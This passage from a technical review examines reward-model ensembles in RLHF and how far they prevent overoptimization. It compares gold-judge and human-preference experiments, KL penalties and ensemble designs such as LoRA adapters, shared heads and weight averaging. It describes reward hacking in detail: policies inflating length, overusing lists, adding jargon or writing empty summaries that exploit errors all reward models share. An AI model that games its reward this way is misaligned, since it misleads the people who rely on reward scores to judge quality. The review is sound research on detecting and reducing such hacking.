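| 44 million | Best-of-12,500 | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| 1.3 billion | Best-of-12,500 | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 7 million | PPO | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | PPO | 56.2% | 63.1% |

The 75% improvement corresponds to winning about 58 comparisons in 100. Most of the best-of-$n$ benefit comes from using five reward models, since the plain mean of their scores does nearly as well as the variance penalty. The formula for combining scores matters more in PPO, where the mean of five 7-million-parameter models was hardly better than a single model.

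The absence of overoptimization is also weaker evidence than it looks. With clean labels, Coste and colleagues had trouble producing overoptimization by best-of-$n$ even with a single reward model, so the ensemble had little to prevent. A single model did overoptimize with noisy labels, but 12,500 responses may be too few to produce the same effect with five models. By the Gaussian formulas of the previous section, five judges with an error correlation of 0.5 have the same bound on overstatement at 12,500 responses as one judge at about 290. An ensemble whose members share half of their error variance could therefore still look safe over the whole range.

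### PPO and the KL penalty

PPO moves the policy much further from its starting point. Without a KL penalty, taking the ensemble's minimum reward or penalizing its variance reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Both methods ended with higher gold scores than averaging the rewards or using a single reward model. Adding a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.01$ to these methods eliminated overoptimization with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed $\beta = 0.2$, which reduced quality considerably.

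This is the most useful result in the paper. A penalty of 0.01 is very weak on its own. At the optimum of the penalized objective, overrating a response by 0.1 multiplies its odds by $e^{0.1/0.2} \approx 1.6$ when $\beta = 0.2$ and by $e^{0.1/0.01} \approx 22{,}000$ when $\beta = 0.01$. The weak penalty can therefore be enough only if the ensemble has removed most of the errors the policy can exploit, or if training stops well before the optimum.

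The members' disagreement suggests that the ensemble did remove many of them. When the policy trained on the mean, the variance of the members' scores rose by a factor of about 2.5 with noisy labels and nearly 3 with clean ones, evidently because the policy was finding responses that some members overrated and others did not. The Gaussian model of the previous section does not describe these runs, because in that model optimizing the mean leaves disagreement unchanged. With a variance penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$ and noisy labels, the variance rose by only about 20%.

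Eisenstein and colleagues object to how these experiments compare gold score with KL divergence. Coste and colleagues measure both at successive points in a single training run. A policy halfway through training may be worse than the best policy at the same KL divergence, so its gold score can understate the score achievable with that reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues instead train a separate policy roughly to convergence for each strength of the KL penalty.

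### The 10,000-step run

Coste and colleagues extended one PPO experiment to 10,000 steps, using 44-million-parameter reward models, noisy labels and $\beta = 0.01$. The ensembles' gold scores remained stable. They conclude from this that ensembling removes the need for early stopping and the risk of overoptimization, and that performance seems to stay close to optimal however far optimization goes.

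The run does not support the claim of "however far", because more steps do not necessarily mean more optimization. With a KL penalty, the policy eventually reaches a point where moving further from the initial policy would increase the penalty more than the reward, and it can stay there for thousands of steps. Testing the claim would also require weakening the penalty, and the same paper's runs without a penalty did overoptimize.

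Exploitation can continue after the gold score levels off. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, policies trained against a single reward model with $\beta = 0.005$ reached a plateau in gold score, which the experimenters attribute to the KL penalty. The training reward kept rising as the policies collected more reward for things like formatting and length. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the total gain in reward was not reflected in the gold judges' scores, depending on the pairing of policy and reward model.

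### What the gold judge cannot register

Suppose the gold judge's score is $g = q + h$, where $q$ is true quality and $h$ is the gold judge's own error. A reward model that learns from its labels learns to predict $g$, so member $j$'s score is roughly

$$r_j = q + h + u_j,$$

where $u_j$ is the member's mistake about the gold judge. The experiment measures the member's error as $r_j - g = u_j$, and $h$ has vanished. Now take a style of answer that lowers quality by 1 and raises $h$ by 2. All five members have learned to like it and the policy adopts it. The gold score goes up by 1, and the experimenters record an improvement.

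In these experiments, the members learn the gold judge's errors, so the experiments are likely to miss shared error. The previous section described the opposite problem, where an anchor with independent noise makes the judges appear to share more error than they do.

Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their study is that its design captures the gap between a reward model and its labels but not the gap between the labels and what people actually want. Their example of the second gap is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. They also warn that the results may not transfer to real settings because reward models are substantially correlated with one another.

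Some sample responses in the ensemble study illustrate the worry. Asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the policies optimized with the minimum or the variance penalty all named Seattle–Tacoma, but they put it 10.7, 23.7, 43 and 70 miles away. Coste and colleagues describe the samples from these methods as strong, and they are better than the long, repetitive answer from PPO with a single reward model. But at most one of the four distances is right, and a gold judge can't penalize the wrong ones if it lacks the correct distance.

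Eisenstein and colleagues found direct evidence that the choice of evaluator matters. They assessed the same policies with a large reward model trained on the same preference data as the ensemble, and with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen those data. Evaluation with PaLM 2 showed more reward hacking in the reinforcement-learning runs, with win rates falling as the policy moved further from its starting point. They conclude that an evaluator trained on the same data as the reward models can overestimate the policy's quality. The gold judge in the ensemble study is even closer to the reward models, since it supplied their labels.

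More recent experiments use better gold judges. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* averages the scores of two 8-billion-parameter reward models built on different pretrained model families and checks them against LLM judges from a third family. The two gold judges agreed with each other on 91.4% of 444 calibration pairs, and the outside judges agreed with the gold average on about 86%. There are no human labels to show which judgment is right on the remaining one pair in seven. Both gold judges also belong to the same series of reward models, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

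Still, a learned gold judge can expose errors that the ensemble members share but it does not make. In the same study, two reward models from different families gave about the same reward whether or not a response accepted a wrong answer that the user had suggested, even though both had been trained on the gold judges' labels. The gold judges scored responses that accepted the wrong answer 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower than those that did not.

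### How much of the error came from the seeds

Changing the seed varies only the random parts of training, so it produces errors specific to each member, which an ensemble is good at removing. All five members still share the errors that come from the labels, the pretrained network or its small size.

Chance matters a great deal. Among the five members that Coste and colleagues optimized individually, the one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did, so ordinary validation could not have identified the safe one. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) offers similar evidence from ten reward models that shared a frozen 2-billion-parameter base and the same training data. The variance of their scores averaged above 4 on each of four test sets, which is a standard deviation of about 2. Some of that spread may come from the arbitrary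 constant $C(x)$ rather than real disagreement.

Label noise probably flatters the ensemble further. If the 25% of wrong labels are random, the response that the gold judge prefers still wins 75% of the time, and with unlimited data the Bradley–Terry fit gives a score gap of

$$\log\frac{0.75}{0.25} \approx 1.10$$

in the right direction. Random mistakes shrink the gaps but don't change which response wins. They do harm only because the data are limited and each reward model fits some of the mistakes. The members disagreed much more at the start of training when the labels were noisy, so part of that harm differed between members, and an ensemble can remove that part. This would explain why ensembles helped more with noisy labels than with clean ones.

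Human errors are harder to remove. If annotators consistently prefer longer answers, their labels will reflect that preference, and neither more data nor more ensemble members will correct it. *AlpacaFarm* reports that its simulated annotators needed added variability to reproduce the overoptimization seen with human labels. Overoptimization was strongest when 13 different simulated annotators were combined with random noise, though noise alone seemed to produce some of it. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) also lists as a limitation of the gold-judge design that model labels are more consistent than human labels.

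Members that differed only by seed still shared some errors. Without a KL penalty, the policy trained on the minimum still overoptimized, so it must have found responses that all five overrated. In the earlier *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained one model on human comparisons of summaries, used it as the source of truth, and fitted ensembles of up to 42 reward models to its labels. All members started from the same pretrained model, but each saw a different random half of the data. Averaging over 42 members should leave little member-specific error, so most of the remaining error was presumably shared. Disagreement among members predicted the remaining error poorly, with a rank correlation of at most 0.36. Gleave and Irving suspect that the common pretrained model made the members too similar. They did not train a policy against these ensembles.

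### Which conclusions survive

The result on combining an ensemble with a small KL penalty holds up best. It compares methods using the same gold judge, so a flaw in that judge affects all of them, though not necessarily equally. Eisenstein and colleagues, whose results on human preference data are otherwise less favorable, also find that KL penalties and more robust reward models complement each other. The general benefit of ensembles over a single reward model also appeared in another model family. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used a 6.7-billion-parameter gold judge with 1.3-billion-parameter reward models and found that a three-headed reward model and a full ensemble of three reached similar gold scores, while ordinary PPO with one reward model overoptimized.

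The policy's small size alone is not a reason to dismiss the findings. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. However, they thought this pattern might break once models could deliberately manipulate a reward model, which neither of theirs could do.

Ensembles do not remove the risk of overoptimization. Coste and colleagues had left open whether ensembles would help when developers keep collecting new labels and retraining the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this with the same gold judge, a 410-million-parameter policy and four rounds of training. In each round, the gold judge labeled responses from the latest policy, and a new reward model was trained on those labels. Averaging the reward models from all rounds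 did not significantly improve on using the newest one. Pooling all the labels to train a single reward model worked best. Taking the mean or the minimum of the reward models' scores came close by the fourth round, but only with larger reward models. Some overoptimization remained after four rounds in every design. These runs used a KL penalty of 0.0001, a hundredth of the earlier value, so they don't test the combination of an ensemble and a larger penalty that had succeeded before.

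*Rent-Seeking Language Models* reports a less favorable result with a stronger penalty. The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy against the minimum of two reward models from different pretrained families, which should share fewer errors than models that differ only in their seeds. The outside judges preferred its responses to those of the starting policy 61.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% for a policy trained against one reward model. The ensemble-trained policy's responses also grew from about 220 tokens to 728. The ensemble result comes from only two training seeds, and the paper does not establish why the minimum did worse.

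## Experiments on human preference data

In a gold-judge experiment, the same network is used to label the training data and to measure whether the policy has improved, so its own errors stay hidden. Eisenstein and colleagues at Google instead trained most of their reward models on human comparisons and then examined what the resulting policies wrote. Their study, which appeared in December 2023 and was revised in August 2024, used models that are small by current standards. Later work still builds on it; for example, Afrin and Shihab drew on it in 2026 to warn that judges with different seeds, or even different models, may still make the same errors under optimization.

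### Twenty-five reward models for each task

An ensemble takes less compute to build if every member starts from the same pretrained network, because developers repeat only the fine-tuning. Coste and colleagues built theirs this way. Gleave and Irving had suspected that a common pretrained network makes the members too similar, and Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by repeating the pretraining as well. They trained T5, an older Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five runs differed only in the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of web text each model saw. They then fine-tuned each of the five models five times for each task, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

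They assembled two kinds of five-member ensemble from these. A *pretrain ensemble* combines reward models with different pretraining seeds, while a *finetune ensemble* combines reward models that share one pretrained model and differ only in their fine-tuning seeds.

The policies' three tasks were to summarize Reddit posts, write a helpful assistant's next reply in a conversation, and summarize news articles without adding anything untrue. The first two came with human comparisons of pairs of responses. Half of the 44,000 dialogue examples went to the reward models. For the news task, the reward models were trained to recognize whether one text follows from another, and a summary earned reward if it followed from its article.

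The policy was a 770-million-parameter T5 for both summarization tasks and a small version of PaLM 2 for dialogue. The experimenters optimized it with best-of-$n$ (with $n$ up to 64 for Reddit summaries and 32 for dialogue) and with PPO, using a range of KL penalties.

They also used two evaluators. The first was a larger T5 reward model, T5-XXL, fine-tuned on the same data as the ensemble members. It was more accurate than the ensemble members, agreeing with 79.5% of held-out human comparisons of Reddit summaries. The second was the large version of PaLM 2, prompted to choose the better response from the optimized policy and the starting policy. They showed it each pair in both orders, to guard against the position bias that affects many LLM judges, and collected eight votes per order.

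### Equally accurate reward models that disagree about the winner

The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary held-out data, so validation accuracy would have given a developer little basis for choosing among them. At 3 billion parameters, their average accuracy was 71.4% on Reddit summaries and 69.2% on dialogue, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 percentage points.

The differences appeared when one reward model chose the best of several summaries and the others scored its choice. These are the average scores at 3 billion parameters:

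| Scored by | Random summary | Best of 2 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward model that chose it | 0.67 | 1.31 | 2.88 |
| Others with the same pretraining | 0.67 | 1.25 | 2.63 |
| Others with different pretraining | 0.67 | 1.16 | 2.35 |

Machine-learning researchers call this *underspecification*. The training data do not fully determine the model, so several runs can perform equally well on data like the training set and still behave differently on other data. Best-of-$n$ moves away from data like the training set by selecting responses that one particular model scores unusually high. When choosing from 64 summaries, two reward models with the same pretraining picked the same one 43% of the time, and two with different pretraining did so 26% of the time, compared with 1.6% expected by chance.

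The table also allows a rough estimate of how much the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds contribute to the differences between reward models. At $n=64$, the summary a model chose scored 2.21 higher than a random summary on that model's own scores. The improvement was 89% as large when scored by models with the same pretraining, and 76% as large when scored by models with different pretraining. If the scores are roughly Gaussian with equal variances, these ratios are the correlations between two models' scores, since selecting on one variable raises a correlated one in proportion to the correlation. In that case, about 76% of the variance of a reward model's scores is common to all the models, 13% comes from the pretraining seed and 11% from the fine-tuning seed. Eisenstein and colleagues don't make this calculation. The Gaussian model predicts the same ratios at every $n$, and the figures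 for $n=2$ fit this, giving 90% and 76%.

Averaging a finetune ensemble of five reduces only the 11% of variance that comes from finetuning, to about 2%. The part common to all the models then makes up 83% of the variance of the mean score. A pretrain ensemble also reduces the 13% that comes from pretraining, which raises the common share to 94%. Different pretraining therefore has a real advantage, but the common part contains shared error as well as true quality, and one cannot tell from the scores how much of each.

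The pretraining effect also appears in models other than T5. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma into reward models using identical preference data. They had each reward model score every word in its vocabulary as the answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based model ranked words about freedom and success higher, while the Gemma-based one ranked words about love and friendship higher.

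This gap narrowed over the first third of training on 77,000 comparisons and then persisted. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to close most of the gap, and reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two at that point. One-word answers are a narrow test, but the result suggests that ensemble members from different families differ in ways that ordinary amounts of preference data do not erase.

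### Best-of-n on human preferences

Both kinds of ensemble chose better responses than a single reward model, and pretrain ensembles did best. The table shows how often the chosen response beat one from the starting policy, as judged by T5-XXL. Both ensembles use the mean of their members' scores.

| Task | Reward models | Single | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, best of 64 | 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
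| | 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| | 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue, best of 32 | 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| | 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| | 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

At the largest size, the pretrain ensemble cut the share of lost comparisons on Reddit summaries by about a third, from 14.7% to 10.0%. The finetune ensemble achieved less than half that reduction. In PaLM 2's judgments, single reward models also did significantly worse on both tasks, and pretrain ensembles did significantly better than finetune ensembles on summaries but not on dialogue.

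It is less clear whether this justifies the extra compute. Five reward models of 770 million parameters each (3.85 billion in total) did about as well as one 3-billion-parameter model on summaries and slightly better on dialogue. Five of 220 million each (1.1 billion in total) did worse than one 770-million-parameter model on both tasks. So a larger reward model is often a reasonable alternative to an ensemble, especially when the ensemble would need five pretraining runs.

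The aggregation rule hardly mattered. For the largest pretrain ensemble on summaries, win rates ranged from 88.3% with the minimum to 90.0% with the mean. Conservative rules did better only with the smallest reward models on summaries, by about one percentage point.

### Where reinforcement learning still overoptimized

PPO moved the policies much further from their starting point than best-of-$n$ did, and reward hacking became visible. The clearest cases involve the 220-million-parameter reward models. These are the T5-XXL scores of dialogue policies at three strengths of the KL penalty, with the mean as the aggregation rule:

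| Reward | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.05$ | $\beta = 0.025$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Finetune ensemble | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Pretrain ensemble | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |

Each entry comes from a separate policy, and in every row the score eventually falls as the penalty weakens. The pretrain ensemble reaches a higher peak and loses much less afterwards, but it still overoptimizes.

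Larger reward models were less prone to overoptimization. With 770 million parameters, the single model's dialogue score fell from 1.83 to 1.51 when the penalty was lowered from the second-weakest setting to the weakest, while both ensembles' scores kept rising. On Reddit summaries at the same size, the finetune ensemble's score also fell at the weakest penalty, but the pretrain ensemble's did not. According to T5-XXL's scores, policies trained against pretrain ensembles overoptimized only when the ensemble members were the smallest models.

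Conservative aggregation did not consistently improve the small ensembles. On dialogue at $\beta = 0.025$, a pretrain ensemble scored 0.64 using the mean minus the standard deviation, compared with 1.22 using the plain mean. On summaries at the weakest penalty, it also scored slightly lower with the conservative rule. Small finetune ensembles did a little better with the conservative rule than with the mean. Coste and colleagues, by contrast, found a clear benefit from penalizing variance in PPO.

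PaLM 2 judged only the policies trained with the largest reward models. Its judgments showed more reward hacking than T5-XXL's, probably because T5-XXL was trained on the same human comparisons as the ensemble and so shared some of its errors.

PaLM 2 is not an unbiased evaluator either. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested three newer language models as evaluators in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* and found that they differed most from human judgment on length and vagueness. If PaLM 2 had similar weaknesses, it would have missed some of the reward hacking too.

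On factual news summaries, ensembles of either kind improved only slightly on single reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues conjecture that every reward model for this task leads the policy to the same easy strategy of writing very little.

### The hacks that survived the ensemble

Eisenstein and colleagues give two real examples of dialogue responses that reward models overrated. One was off topic, but only some of the models scored it well, so the ensemble corrected the error. The other was long-winded and did not answer the question, but every model gave it a positive score, so the ensemble did not correct the error.

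To find errors of the second kind, they looked for large changes in the policies' outputs relative to both the starting policy and the preference data. They then trained policies against the mean score of a pretrain ensemble of 770-million-parameter models, and against each member separately. Several tendencies appeared in both sets of policies.

In dialogue, the policy started answering with lists. About 8% of responses in the preference data had this format, compared with about half of the policy's answers after training against the ensemble. Training against three of the five members individually had the same effect. Eisenstein and colleagues describe the hacks they found as errors that all members share, but the evidence for lists is a little weaker, because a preference in three members can be enough to raise the mean score. It would be useful to know whether using the minimum score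 instead would have prevented the shift to lists.

The policy's Reddit summaries doubled in length. In the training data, the preferred summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones but much shorter than the policy's. The policy also copied more from the original post, as measured by the longest sequence of characters that appears in the same order in both the post and the summary. This measure doubled too, but because the summaries were twice as long, this does not show that a larger fraction of each one was copied.

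Training for factual accuracy had the opposite effect on length, and news summaries rapidly became shorter and lost their numbers. One article in the study is about a 37-year-old former footballer charged with fraud along with three brothers. The summary "A man has appeared in court" follows from that article but leaves out nearly everything a reader would want to know. A reward model that checks only whether a summary follows from the article would be correct to give this one a high score. The mistake is rewarding only that property, and an ensemble of five flawless judges of the same property would reward the same summary.

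### Why all the members agreed

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the shared hacks to how far the policy had moved from the reward models' training data. Earlier work had found that members of a neural network ensemble disagree usefully near the decision boundary, where the evidence is mixed, but can be far too confident about inputs unlike any in the training set. A policy can start producing such inputs during training, and on this account the reward models then all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

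A simple example shows why disagreement doesn't stop this. Suppose five reward models have learned that longer summaries are somewhat better, and they add 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 points for each unit of extra length. Lengths in the training data vary by about one unit, so the models almost agree on those summaries. For a summary ten units longer, the mean bonus is 5.0 and the standard deviation is 0.71, since both grow in proportion to the extra length. The minimum is 4.0 and the mean minus standard deviation is 4.3, and both also keep rising with length. Even a variance penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$ keeps rewarding extra length up to 100 units. Real reward models are not linear, but the problem only requires that they have all learned from their data to reward the same trait.

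Other common measures of uncertainty, such as Monte Carlo dropout, may fail in the same way. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of a network and measures how much the output varies. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest, but did not test, methods that account for how far a response is from the preference data. Such methods would treat a response unlike anything the raters saw as uncertain even when all ensemble members agree.

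Their explanation suits the doubled summaries better than the lists. A reply in list format is not unlike the training data, since about one response in twelve had that format. What changed was how often the policy used it, and this needs no extrapolation at all. By the formula for the optimal policy, a constant bonus $\delta$ for using a list multiplies the odds of a list by $e^{\delta/\beta}$. The dialogue runs in question used $\beta = 0.05$. If the policy began at 8%, reaching 50% requires the odds to grow by a factor of 11.5, so

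$$\delta = 0.05 \times \log 11.5 \approx 0.12.$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 0.12 means that a rater would choose the list 53% of the time, all else being equal. A preference that small would make lists less than one percentage point more common among preferred responses than among rejected ones, and Eisenstein and colleagues report roughly 8% for both. The actual policy may not have reached the optimum, and the gap surely varied between prompts. Still, the calculation suggests that a preference too small to notice in the data can lead a policy to use lists in half of its answers, and averaging five reward models that have all learned the preference would not remove it.

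### Format biases in newer reward models

Later experiments confirm that a small amount of biased data can bias a reward model. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed all responses with lists or bold text from a preference dataset and trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the rest. Given two responses that were identical except for list formatting, this model chose the list 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the response with a list was always preferred. When these made up 0.7% of the dataset, at most about 500 pairs, the model chose lists 77.5% of the time. The same proportion of pairs favoring bold text raised its preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

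Training each member with a different seed would not protect the ensemble against the bias in those 500 pairs, because every member would still train on them. Giving each member a random half of the data would not help much either, since each half would contain about the same proportion of biased pairs.

Zhang and colleagues ranked responses with four of these reward models and trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on each set of rankings. All four policies amplified the bias, using more lists and bold text than the starting policy, which already favored both formats. This was true even of the policy whose reward model was trained without any biased pairs. That reward model still had a 57.5% preference for bold, which shows that some of the bias can survive the removal of every relevant example. The remaining bias may come from the underlying language model, which had already been through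 preference training.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for such biases in four reward models built on Gemma and Llama, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same public set of comparisons. They rewrote responses to add one feature at a time, such as length, list structure, jargon or vagueness, and asked people to judge 100 pairs for each feature. The reward models' strong preference for list structure mostly matched people's choices, but their preferences on jargon and vagueness differed from the human majority's more than half the time.

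The training data partly explain these biases. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one response used jargon, raters had chosen that response 54.4% of the time. Jargon may accompany expertise in ordinary responses, but a reward model that learns to reward jargon will still do so when someone adds it for no reason. The published figures are averages over the four reward models, so they do not show that every model had every bias.

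Christian and colleagues used the same collection for their 77,000 comparisons, and their reward models also came from the Gemma and Llama families. The two studies suggest that different pretraining can preserve some differences between ensemble members, while training on the same data gives them similar format biases. An ensemble can average out the differences but not the shared biases, though changing the data can reduce those biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on pairs in which the response with the added feature was labeled worse, and the rate of conflict with human majorities fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The improvement is modest, but it addresses errors that additional members trained on the original data would share.

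### Why the gold-judge experiments looked better

Coste and colleagues reported that a conservative ensemble with a small KL penalty prevented overoptimization, while Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. But in both studies, ensembles generally beat single reward models, and policies still overoptimized against ensembles when the KL penalty was weak enough. Their best-of-$n$ results also don't directly conflict. Coste and colleagues sampled up to 12,500 responses, compared with 64 for Eisenstein and colleagues.

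Model size and ensemble diversity cannot explain why Coste and colleagues got a more optimistic result than the Google study. Their reward models were smaller, with at most 1.3 billion parameters, and the members of each ensemble shared a pretrained network, which is the kind of ensemble that did worse in the Google study. If only size and diversity mattered, their ensembles should have been easier to exploit.

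The labels are a more plausible cause. Coste and colleagues added random label noise, and averaging corrects for that better than for habits that human raters share.

The source of the training pairs probably mattered too. Coste and colleagues drew both responses in each pair from the policy's starting model, so their reward models trained on the kind of text the policy would produce first. In Google's dialogue experiments, the pairs came from a different model, with 52 billion parameters, so the policy's first outputs were less like the text the reward models had trained on. Those reward models also had less data, about 22,000 pairs instead of 46,000.

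The Google policies also trained for more steps (20,000 at each penalty, compared with 3,000 in most of the earlier runs), although the two studies' steps may differ in size. The penalties are hard to compare because the effect of a given $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards, so a $\beta$ of 0.01 may be safe for one ensemble and far too weak for another.

Only the evaluator has been varied on its own, in the comparison of T5-XXL with PaLM 2, so the relative importance of these features is uncertain. In an earlier experiment, researchers at Anthropic trained two reward models on separate parts of a preference dataset, optimized a policy against one and evaluated it with the other. The second model's scores lagged behind the first's as the policy moved away from its starting point. This gap may understate the hacking because the evaluator, like T5-XXL, had too much in common with the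 training reward. Eisenstein and colleagues note that both reward models were pretrained on the same data, so any errors they shared would have narrowed the measured gap.

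## Comparisons of ensemble designs

Separately pretrained reward models made the best ensembles in the Google experiments, but pretraining five networks takes a lot of compute. Even five fine-tuned copies of a single network take five times as long as one copy to score each response. To reduce the compute, researchers have tried designs in which the members share most of their parameters or are merged into one model, but members with more in common are likely to share more errors.

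### Adapters on one network

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a network without changing its original weights. To a $d \times d$ weight matrix $W$, it adds a trained product $BA$, where $B$ is $d \times r$, $A$ is $r \times d$, and $r$ is much smaller than $d$. An ensemble then needs only one copy of $W$, plus a small pair $A_n, B_n$, called an adapter, for each member. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, built five-member ensembles this way and trained only 1.25% of the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter reward model. This saves memory, but scoring a response still takes about five passes through the network, because each adapter changes the computation inside it.

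The adapters start from different random values. Zhai and colleagues found that this left them too similar for their disagreement to be useful, so they added a term to the training objective that forces them apart. It stacks the matrices $A_1, \dots, A_N$ into one tall matrix $\mathbf{A}$ and rewards a high value of

$$\frac{\|\mathbf{A}\|_*}{\|\mathbf{A}\|_F},$$

where the numerator is the sum of the singular values of $\mathbf{A}$ and the denominator is the square root of the sum of their squares. Five identical adapters give the same ratio as one adapter alone. If the five have equal singular values but their rows point in entirely different directions, the ratio is $\sqrt5 \approx 2.2$ times larger.

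The diversity term makes the adapters' weights differ, but their errors can still be similar. Two adapters can detect an answer's length from different directions in the network's activations and still favor long answers equally. The rest of the objective fits only the mean of the five scores, so it doesn't change if one member scores a response a point higher and another scores it a point lower. Some of the members' disagreement may therefore be unrelated to uncertainty about the reward.

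One fully fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter reward model predicted human preferences for helpful dialogue with 68.5% accuracy, compared with 71.0% for five plain adapters and 72.0% for five adapters with the diversity term. With a much smaller model on summaries, all three were within 0.3 points of one another. A policy trained on the diverse adapters' mean score still overoptimized, and stopping this in the summarization runs required a penalty on the standard deviation. Zhai and colleagues compared their full method with ordinary training against a single reward model, but not with training against five fully fine-tuned reward models, so it is unclear how much protection is lost by sharing a network.

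### Many heads on a shared trunk

A still cheaper ensemble shares everything except the last layer. The earlier layers, or *trunk*, turn a prompt and response into a list of features $\phi(x,y)$, and each member has its own *head*, a set of weights $w_j$ that turns those features into a score:

$$r_j(x,y) = w_j^\top \phi(x,y).$$

Each head adds only a few thousand weights to a trunk of several billion, and scoring with five heads takes hardly longer than scoring with one.

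Heads on a shared trunk can differ only in how they weigh the same features. If the trunk produces the same features for an answer with the right date and one with the wrong date, every head scores the two answers equally. With a frozen trunk, fitting a head to preference pairs is a logistic regression, which usually has a single best solution, so heads trained to convergence on the same pairs will end up the same whatever their starting values. To keep the heads different, developers have to train them on different data, stop training early or train the trunk along with them.

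The evidence on multi-headed reward models is mixed. The three-headed model in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* roughly matched a full ensemble, but Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, cite an earlier comparison in which adapter ensembles resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads. Adapters would be expected to do better because they can change the features as well as how those features are weighted.

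### Averaging weights instead of scores

In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tune $M$ reward models from the same pretrained network and then average their weights into a single reward model. Training takes $M$ runs, but scoring takes no more compute than with one model.

Averaging the weights of two unrelated neural networks would normally ruin both. It works here because fine-tuning moves each model only a short distance from their common starting point. Over short distances a network's output is roughly linear in its weights, so

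$$r(x,y;\bar\theta) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_i r(x,y;\theta_i),$$

and the merged model behaves much like the plain mean of the members' scores. The members must share their pretraining for this to work, which rules out the kind of diversity that helped most in the Google experiments. Ramé and colleagues vary the order of the data, the learning rate and the dropout rate, and start some members from different checkpoints of the instruction-tuned model. A merged model also gives only one score, so there is no disagreement to penalize.

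Averaging the reward models' weights only approximates averaging their scores, and the difference can be useful. When Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the training labels, the weight average reproduced fewer of the swapped labels than the score average did. It was also more accurate on summaries from new policies, by a fraction of a percentage point.

A simplified model can explain why averaging the weights of reward models suppresses rarely learned errors more than averaging their scores does. In this model, each training run learns feature $j$ with probability $p_j$, and a feature affects the score only if the earlier layers extract it and the last layer gives it weight. Averaging the scores of many runs preserves a share $p_j$ of the feature's effect. Averaging the weights averages the two stages separately, so it preserves only $p_j^2$. If one run in five learns an error, averaging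 scores keeps 20% of its effect, while averaging weights keeps 4%.

A bias that every run learns has $p_j = 1$ and keeps its full strength whether one averages scores or weights. By the same formula, weight averaging can even strengthen such a bias relative to features that fewer runs learn. Suppose every run learns to reward length, but only 80% learn to notice a subtle factual error. Averaging scores then gives length 1.25 times as much influence relative to accuracy as it has in a run that learned both, and averaging weights gives it 1.56 times as much. Ramé and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but they acknowledge that if all the members rely on length, the merged model probably will too.

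The training experiments used Reddit summaries, with preference labels from a large PaLM language model. A policy trained against a merger of six reward models beat one trained against the best single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. Merging ten delayed the policy's eventual decline but did not raise its peak performance, perhaps because the last four members were less accurate. The same PaLM model labeled the training pairs and judged the comparisons, so the 79.4% would not reveal errors in its judgment. Policies trained against merged models also scored higher under a separately pretrained reward model.

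Ramé and colleagues made only a limited comparison between merged reward models and an ordinary ensemble. To save computation, they gave the ensemble only two members. A merger of two models did better than that ensemble, but they never tested a merger of six against an ensemble of six.

### Splitting a reward model and merging it again

Fu and Xue create the diversity inside one model. They copy the feed-forward block in each transformer layer into eight initially identical "experts". One expert processes every token, with a fixed weight of 0.75. For each token, a learned router also activates two, four or six of the other seven experts, which share the remaining 0.25. The experts diverge during training because they process different tokens.

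A weighted average then merges the eight blocks back into one. The shared expert keeps its weight of 0.75, and the other seven weights come from a short calibration on 1,000 preference pairs from the training data. If those seven weights were equal, each expert would contribute less than 4% of the merged block.

Fu and Xue measured the costs with a 1.1-billion-parameter reward model:

| Design | Training time | Time to score a batch |
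|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 1.0 hour | 382 ms |
| Ensemble of four | 4.0 hours | 1,544 ms |
| Eight experts, unmerged | 1.5 hours | 914 ms |
| Eight experts, merged | 2.0 hours | 382 ms |

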